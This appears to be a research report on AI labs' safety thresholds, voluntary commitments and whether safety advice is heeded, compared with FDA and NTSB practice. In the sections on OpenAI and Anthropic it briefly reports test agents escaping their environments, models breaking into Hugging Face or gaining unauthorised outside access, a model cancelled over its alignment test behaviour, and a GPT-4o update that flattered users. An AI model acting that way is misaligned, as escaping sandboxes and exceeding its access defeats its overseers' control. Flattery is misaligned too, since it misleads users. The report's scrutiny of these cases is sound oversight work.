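### Has OpenAI's leadership rejected SAG's advice?

There appears to be no public case of OpenAI's leadership rejecting a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Astra system card says that an internal report on the safeguards informed SAG's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. That suggests SAG and the leadership agreed, but OpenAI does not say what SAG recommended or whether it attached conditions.

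We can infer little about how often rejections happen from the lack of a known one. OpenAI does not have to publish a disagreement, and SAG's members are senior employees who may be less likely than former staff to talk to journalists.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

A year earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had both acted on lower thresholds before they were sure that a model had crossed one. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, which called for tighter security around the model's weights and stronger filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the need, as it had for earlier models.

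In June 2025, OpenAI said it was preparing for models that would reach its High threshold in biology by strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web for users. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and turned on the safeguards as a precaution.

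In both cases, the threshold let the company know months ahead roughly what safeguards it would need, so its engineers could build them before the model was finished. Neither company is known to have delayed its launch. A threshold is more useful when it leads a company to prepare early than when it forces a delay at the end, provided that the safeguards are good enough.

Acting as a precaution also lets a company protect people before it settles a difficult scientific question. OpenAI still had not settled the question when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored above the warning mark on three of four biology tests. On one set of virology questions, the model got 56% right, compared with a warning mark of 31%, roughly what a strong human expert would score. OpenAI said that laboratory studies might still change its mind, but it again treated the model as High, so the safeguards stay on in the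 meantime.

Critical was harder, because OpenAI had no published Critical safeguards to switch on.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

A company can also change a threshold before any model reaches it. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked whether its models were becoming dangerously persuasive. At the Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracked under the framework.

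OpenAI gave two reasons. Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely on its usage rules, which forbid political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for abuse after release.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected specialists' reactions to the update. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a biological weapon. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, replied that persuasion could be gravely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just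 as their models were getting closer to it.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society must handle much of the problem but argued that OpenAI must still do its share. He also cited an evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model that recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, OpenAI's label for dangers it studies without setting formal thresholds.

That recommendation seems right. Persuasion is hard to measure, which is a good reason not to let a single score block a launch, but also a reason to keep working on better tests. OpenAI has replaced the threshold with usage rules, which restrict what customers may do, and monitoring, which finds abuse after it has started. Unlike a threshold, neither gives anyone a reason to hold back a model that turns out to be far more persuasive than the last one.

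OpenAI partly reversed course in May 2026, when it listed harmful manipulation in its governance framework. It set out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, with examples of each, but none for manipulation, so there is no manipulation threshold for a model to cross. OpenAI said its approach to manipulation was still exploratory.

Another change in April 2025 mattered more for Astra. Under the old framework, OpenAI could have released Astra only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards on. The standard version might have passed, because it rarely completed requests for exploits. OpenAI would have struggled to justify a medium score for Daybreak Blue unless it counted customer vetting as a safeguard. Either way, OpenAI would have had to commit to a grade that outsiders could dispute.

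### Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, this could result in "a world that is less safe".

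The argument is sound if other developers are less careful and would keep going, and if a company that stops would lose influence over the technology and how governments regulate it. A pause by Anthropic would then leave the most advanced models with less careful developers. Anthropic does not oppose all pauses, and in June 2026 it called for a global pause in AI development.

But every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops, even if each would prefer that they all stop. Critics had already raised this problem when OpenAI introduced its clause on adjusting safeguards after a rival's release. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing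 the company says about safety is "carved in stone".

A promise to pause is also most useful when rivals are pushing ahead, since that is when a company will be most tempted to continue. Anthropic could have kept the commitment but allowed an exception whenever it could show that a pause would increase the overall danger. It would then have had to prove this each time it wanted to continue.

OpenAI's slowdown in August was a small test of Anthropic's view that rivals will not automatically follow a company that pauses. The result supports that view, since Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not join in. A few days before OpenAI described its pause in training, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need one if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But OpenAI still released its most capable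 model in early September, so a short pause evidently did not set it back much. We can't infer much from this about a year-long pause, which would set a company back far more.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that summer. Axios reports that this happened because someone had accidentally given them internet access, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment. The difference matters for judging the models, but it is less reassuring about Anthropic, because the company's case for continuing depended on its safeguards working in practice.

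### Did the thresholds change anything?

The thresholds affected safeguards more than anything else. ASL-3 and the High rating in biology both led to new filters and security measures. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, and says it has strengthened its protections with each launch since. Astra's rating led OpenAI to extend its monitoring and restrict the model's hacking abilities. Some of this would have happened anyway, especially after the Hugging Face incident, but engineers knew from the thresholds what to prepare for, and safety staff had a rule to cite.

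The effect on release dates was smaller. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration that it planned to. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so we don't know how long the delay was. The August 7 finding can't have delayed the launch by more than 27 days, because Astra launched 27 days later, and OpenAI needed some of those days for ordinary testing.

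OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because of how the model behaved in alignment tests. It did not attribute the decision to a capability threshold.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than setting a fixed length. That flexibility is sensible because two weeks may be too long for one problem and far too short for another, but it leaves the company to decide how much time is enough. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the answer will depend on market pressure and how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

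Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, notes that OpenAI's test agents escaped their environments at least three times in the three weeks before it announced the finding about Astra. OpenAI had lowered some safeguards for those tests, but the escapes still show the limits of a rule that depends on a formal rating. The models that broke into Hugging Face did not include Astra, and OpenAI had not publicly rated any model Critical at the time.

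## Have companies kept their public safety promises?

AI companies have generally kept the promises that were easy to keep, such as describing what a new model can do, and have been slower to publish their safety tests. The clearest broken promise is by Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, which both agreed in 2024 to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and had not done so by June 2026. In most other disputes it is hard to say whether a company broke a promise, because the promises let companies decide which models were covered and rarely set a deadline.

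Companies can change the capability thresholds they set for themselves, but no company can revise these voluntary commitments alone, because governments asked for them and many companies signed the same text.

### What did the companies promise?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, which range from watermarks to research on climate change. In the two that bear directly on releases, companies promised to have independent experts help red-team each major new model and to publish a report on each significant release.

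Sixteen companies made a second set of promises in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed again, and Mistral, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among the newcomers. The table draws on the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

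| Promise | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Independent experts help red-team major releases | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Who tests, and for how long |
| Reporting | Publish safety tests, limitations and results of adversarial testing | Report capabilities and limitations, and explain any role outsiders had in assessing risks | When to publish, and in how much detail |
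| Safety framework | None | Publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025 | Where to set the thresholds |
| Holding back a model | None | Do not develop or deploy it if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Whether the risks are low enough |

Neither set of promises requires a company to follow a tester's advice. A company could keep them all and still override its evaluators if it concluded that the remaining risk was below its own threshold.

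The promises are also limited to the most advanced models. The White House reporting promise originally applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company did not have to report on a new model that was slightly behind a rival's best. The Seoul promises apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and in both cases the company itself makes the comparison.

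At the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments, which they split into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or some authority. Two researchers independently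 scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the full research group settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The scores varied even more by commitment:

| Commitment | Average score |
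|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another for protecting model weights. The top score is also less impressive than it looks because half the companies made no audio or images and got the points automatically.

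The averages don't show that companies disclosed less about safety testing, which matters most for release decisions, than about capabilities. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Eight showed that outsiders had red-teamed their models, and five had published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list.

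A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, though it may still have done so. Apart from the reporting commitment, companies never promised to publish what they did, and they have good reasons not to reveal how they guard their models' weights. The method is therefore a poor test of most promises, though it is fair for a promise to publish.

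The scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. The scoring period included March 2024, when Meta's managers rejected a parental control that staff wanted for AI companions. That dispute was not public at the time, and the researchers would have excluded news reports of it anyway.

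### What do the safety frameworks commit companies to?

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared these frameworks with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 weighted criteria to grade what the companies had committed to on paper, not whether they had done it.

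Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. A company can therefore keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework without committing to much.

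Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice already found among its competitors on each criterion. On governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Nuclear power may be an unfair standard for such a young industry, as they partly acknowledge, but it is hard to argue that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it.

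### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at both what companies say and what they do. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas and came from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

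Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, including the commitment Anthropic withdrew in February. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

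The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Payment doesn't necessarily bias the results, but it gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing of one model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Outsiders may have tested the model before its public release, as envisaged in the White House commitments, but too late to affect its use inside OpenAI.

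There are reasons for some caution about the letter grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute cannot verify most of what companies tell it. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in an edition for which it did not return the survey. Missing information may explain part of the fall, but the reviewers also cited serious harms from xAI's chatbot.

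Whether a company has published a framework is much less subjective. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those had published one. The other two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had not done so about sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no framework either, but they had never promised one.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework. Meta has also released open-weight models, and it has published one. Since Mistral can't take back a model after releasing it, it has more reason than most companies to decide beforehand which risks are too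 high.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without publishing a safety report. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the release almost certainly fell under the White House reporting promise, and Google's benchmark claim strongly supports their view.

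Google gave two explanations in early April. It told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google would collect feedback from a limited release and publish a model card (its name for a system card) when the finished product came out. But Google had already offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

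The model card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. On April 28, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave the results of specific tests. The new version mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not identify them. In April, before either version came out, Fortune asked Google whether AISI had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer.

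In a letter to the head of Google DeepMind on August 29, 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word (PauseAI UK, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. PauseAI UK, which organised the letter, campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Its director told TIME that the group singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London, so the choice does not mean that Google was the worst offender.

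Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. In a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), it said that its models undergo rigorous checks by AISI and others as part of development, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". It told TIME that Apollo Research and two other companies had also tested the model. It also said that AISI had received the model only after the March release. Any findings from AISI therefore came too late to influence the decision to release the model publicly.

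Google probably didn't break a promise, strictly speaking, by publishing its report late, because the White House commitments set no deadline. Still, publishing it three weeks after launch defeated much of its purpose. The case is stronger that Google broke its Seoul promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, help assess a model's risks. Unlike the general transparency promise, that one has no exception for sensitive information. Google said nothing about AISI's role for five months, even when journalists asked.

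PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes much the same distinction. It alleges that Google violated only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but explicitly violated its promise to explain outsiders' involvement. Google could reply that the second promise also has no deadline and that it did eventually answer, but by that reasoning a company could never break the promise as long as it intended to answer one day.

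### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in 2025. Nolan reports that the company argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

If OpenAI was right about the model's abilities, it kept its promises. It used a large exemption in the original White House reporting promise, which does not cover models weaker than the best ones available. The Seoul promises probably do not cover such models either.

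The exemption makes some sense, because a weaker model is less likely to introduce a new catastrophic danger, and full reports take time. But models that do not advance the frontier can still harm users. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, was a routine change to an existing model. A short report explaining why OpenAI thought GPT-4.1 posed no new risks would have taken little effort and let outsiders check the claim.

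OpenAI had already been late with a safety report in February 2025, when it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It published the system card 22 days after the launch, and Google would later take the same time to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before the launch. Like Google, it had the results when it decided to launch, but outsiders saw them too late to question that decision.

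xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had yet to publish a safety report at the end of August, according to TIME, whose article includes no explanation from the company. xAI never signed the White House commitments. At Seoul, however, it affirmed its commitment to publicly report the capabilities and limitations of its frontier models. Unless xAI thought Grok 4 fell short of the frontier, its silence is harder to defend than OpenAI's over GPT-4.1. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had some xAI test results to grade, but one of them found "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

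### What makes a company more likely to keep a promise?

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for precise promises and specify what would count as proof. Precision makes a broken promise easier to spot. It is hard to prove that a company has failed to "empower" its safety team, but easy to see that Mistral has no framework. It is less clear that precision makes companies behave better. The White House's request for a programme to detect insider threats was fairly specific, yet at most three of the 16 companies showed that they had one.

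A deadline seems to help more. Most of the leading signatories published the frameworks that Seoul required, but safety reports, which had no deadline, came weeks after the models. This comparison somewhat overstates the deadline's effect, because OpenAI had already adopted its framework in 2023. A useful deadline for a safety report would be the day of release, defined as the day the public can first use the model. Under that definition, Google could not have postponed its report by calling the model experimental.

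Outside checkers have had some effect even without formal powers. The White House set up no way to monitor its commitments, so researchers, journalists and campaigners have monitored them instead. Google did not say when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro until after the parliamentarians' letter, having ignored earlier questions from the press. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He is not a neutral judge, since his institute runs the survey, but more than half the companies now answer it, and hardly any were interested at first.

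The evidence on how rivals affect one another is mixed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74% in the White House study, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Members may copy good practice from one another, and the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But members are also among the richest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most to lose from bad publicity, which may explain their higher scores. Bad practice can also spread. When one leading company publishes its safety report three weeks late without consequences, others have less reason to delay a launch until theirs is ready.

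Some promises now have legal force. In California, a large developer that violates its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise less in them, since a company that only says it "may consider" a pause can't easily be fined for not pausing.

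## How often is non-binding safety advice followed in other fields?

In medicines and transport, decision-makers follow most of the safety advice they get. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees with its outside advisers on eight or nine decisions in ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has reported that about 82% of its recommendations are accepted. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI companies, because the public record consists of cases that came to light for particular reasons. The agencies' long-running counts show what a useful figure for AI would have to measure, but it would be a mistake to apply their rates to AI companies.

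### How the FDA's advisory committees work

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Before deciding, the FDA may consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside doctors and scientists, along with patient, community and industry representatives. By law the meetings are open to the public, with rare exceptions. Members vote on questions from the FDA, such as whether the evidence supports approval, and then explain their votes. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* notes that a yes-or-no vote may hide a member's uncertainty. The vote is an advisory finding as this report uses the term, because the FDA can go against it.

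The FDA has a good deal of influence over the advice it gets, because it chooses whether to hold a meeting and how to word the questions. Many of the voters also change from one meeting to the next. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that half of the voters were temporary members who had joined for their expertise on a particular topic.

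### How often the FDA agrees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008-2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared 376 committee votes with the FDA's later actions and found that the agency disagreed with 22% of the votes. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 62 cases and more lenient in 21. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, but media coverage and advisers' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

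*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and compares 298 votes with the FDA's decisions. The FDA agreed with 88% of these votes. When it disagreed about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than the committee. It approved 20 new drugs that committees had opposed, and never approved five that they had supported.

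Most of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues counted what the FDA had done within a year, while Daval and colleagues also checked again in November 2022:

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after an unfavourable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
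| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved eight that they opposed. It was therefore stricter than its advisers in 73% of disagreements, close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found. Over the following years it approved more drugs from both groups, so it agreed with more of the favourable votes and fewer of the unfavourable ones.

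The overall agreement rate is weak evidence of whether the FDA heeds warnings. Committees favour most of the drugs they review, so an FDA that ignored them and approved everything would still have agreed with 147 of the 207 votes, or 71%. The agreement rate after unfavourable votes is more useful for a comparison with AI.

Even that rate is hard to interpret, because an approval after an unfavourable vote is not always an override. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, which is long enough for a company to run another trial. The FDA's Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee advised the agency to wait for trial results before approving a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, and the FDA waited. The same committee had given similar advice about selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, by eight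 votes to five, but the FDA overrode it and approved the drug before the results arrived. The FDA may also have partly heeded some unfavourable votes by approving a drug for fewer patients, but Daval and colleagues could not check this systematically.

The FDA was slower to act on votes about the safety of products already on sale. Brennan reports that the FDA went against 13 of the 27 such votes in Zhang and colleagues' study. In 12 of those, it did not take a recommended step, such as adding a warning or withdrawing the product, within a year. Daval and colleagues found only three disagreements in 26 safety votes, but their study covered different years, left out medical devices and gave the FDA longer to act.

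### Aducanumab

The best-known recent dispute concerned aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Two large trials had given conflicting results. On November 6, 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it could reasonably treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. According to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, members felt that both the FDA and Biogen were nudging the favourable trial forward.

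The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before showing that it helps patients, if the drug has an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For aducanumab, that effect was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain characteristic of Alzheimer's. In a memo to the committee's chair that day, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) acknowledged that the meeting had not directly covered this route. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

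I would call the approval an override, because the committee's concern was that nobody had shown that the drug helped patients, and the FDA put it on sale with that concern unresolved. The FDA could argue that it did not contradict the vote, since the committee had rejected one trial as evidence of benefit and the approval rested on plaque. But once the FDA had changed the basis for its decision, the natural step would have been to reconvene the committee and ask whether reducing plaque was likely to help patients.

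Three committee members resigned within days. pharmaphorum's *Double resignation over Aduhelm approval depletes FDA's CNS adcomm* reports the first two resignations, by the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman. The third member, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history", according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*. Kesselheim, a critic of the FDA, also co-authored Daval's study, though its counts come from public records. A congressional inquiry later found that the FDA had collaborated inappropriately with Biogen during the review.

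In January 2024, Biogen announced that it was discontinuing aducanumab and ending the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the committee's question was never properly answered. The company said it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments and that safety and effectiveness had played no part in the decision.

### Did the votes change the FDA's decisions?

The FDA and its advisers read the same trials, so they would often agree even if neither influenced the other. If each were right about 90% of drugs and their mistakes were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. They would therefore agree 82% of the time, which is close to the actual rates.

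Daval and colleagues give three possible explanations for the high agreement: the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may set up the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 studies and found only one that tried to estimate the votes' influence. In that study, by Lavertu and Weimer in 2011, approval was more likely and faster when a larger majority voted for it, after allowing for several other factors. This is some evidence of influence, although a drug with excellent trial results tends to win both a large majority and a quick approval.

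To measure influence properly, we would need to know what the FDA intended before the vote, and the same is true of AI companies. OpenAI's well-being council is an unusually informative case because its advisers objected to adult mode after OpenAI had told them it planned to launch it.

The FDA can also avoid going against its advisers by not consulting them. Daval and colleagues cite research showing that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Agreement rates leave out the other 94%. In 2025 the FDA held seven of these meetings and went against three of the seven votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. But that September the head of the FDA's drug centre said of panels on individual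 drugs, "I don't think they're needed", according to KFF Health News's *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap.

### Recommendations after transport accidents

The NTSB cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it tells recipients, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." Since 1967, it has issued more than 15,800 recommendations to government agencies, manufacturers, transport companies and unions.

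Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, give a timetable for whatever it adopts, and explain any refusal. The NTSB must publish the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. It asks other recipients to answer within 90 days too, or 30 for urgent matters.

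The NTSB then tracks each recommendation until it closes the case, which usually takes several years. Its *Status Explanation* defines the possible outcomes. The NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient has done what it asked or met the same goal another way, and as unacceptable if the recipient never replies, takes too long, or refuses and further argument seems pointless. If the recipient convinces the NTSB that the idea would not work, the NTSB closes the recommendation as "reconsidered", which counts as neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

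One case in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, closed in April 2026, concerns a 2022 seaplane crash that killed all ten people on board. A small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controlled the plane's pitch. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or take apart the mechanism. The fix was cheap and ten people had died, so it would have been hard to refuse.

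The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports acceptance rates between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008. The rate is meant to show the share of recommendations that recipients accepted, but the table does not specify how the NTSB treated open or reconsidered cases. The rate is so steady that it is probably cumulative since 1967, and a cumulative rate barely changes in a bad year. For example, a cumulative rate of 82% would fall by less than one percentage point if recipients rejected all 131 recommendations that the NTSB issued in 2025.

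A different problem with single-year figures is that they leave out recommendations that are still open. In 2025, the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, so recipients did what it wanted in 88% of those cases. But a recommendation can stay open for years while the NTSB keeps arguing with a reluctant recipient, and it doesn't count as a refusal during that time.

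The rate also varies by recipient. Journalists at InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center examined recommendations made to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly 25% had been closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

Officials may also act quickly on some recommendations but take much longer with the rest. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB made urgent recommendations that March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB issued 50 more when it finished its investigation in early 2026. Six months later, its chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), said the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the serious safety gaps behind the crash.

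### What these rates can tell us about AI

Both systems publish the advice, as a vote or a written recommendation, so anyone can see when the FDA or an airline regulator goes against it. This makes a refusal more embarrassing. AI companies can usually reject advice privately, so they probably follow it less often than these rates suggest. Publication also lets researchers count every case, not only those that leak or that a company announces.

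The recipients of the advice also have different incentives. The FDA does not profit from drug sales and takes some of the blame if a drug hurts people, whereas an AI executive who delays a launch loses revenue. This again suggests that safety advice would be followed less often in AI, although regulators also worry about companies' finances. In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy, against its committee's advice. According to Forrest and colleagues, the official who overruled the agency's own reviewers had cited the danger that a rejection might ruin the manufacturer.

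Whether following the advice requires action may matter even more. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so the FDA can follow an unfavourable vote by doing nothing. To follow a vote to restrict a drug already on sale, it has to act, and Zhang and colleagues found far more disagreement in those cases. An AI company with a launch date is closer to the second situation, because the model will be released unless someone intervenes.

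The duty to reply probably raises acceptance in transport, because anyone who rejects a recommendation must give reasons that the public can read. Most AI companies don't have to answer their testers this way, which is another reason the NTSB's acceptance rate seems too optimistic as a guide to AI.

Counting over many years smooths out unusual ones, but the length of the follow-up period can raise or lower the measured rate. The NTSB's rate rises when recipients comply years late, while the FDA's agreement with unfavourable votes falls as new evidence arrives. AI companies replace their models within months, so advice that a company took three years to follow would be useless. The FDA's one-year figures are therefore the better comparison, although even a year is long for an AI model.

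The FDA tends to consult committees about drugs it is unsure of, while AI testers also examine routine releases and report small faults that engineers can repair in days. AI companies may therefore agree with their testers more often than the FDA agrees with its committees, and still override them on the launches that matter most. A count of how often AI companies follow safety advice would have to separate requests for a repair from advice not to release. OpenAI promises to document what its Safety Advisory Group recommends, so it could make that count for its own launches and publish it.

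## Are evaluators less candid when their findings can be ignored?

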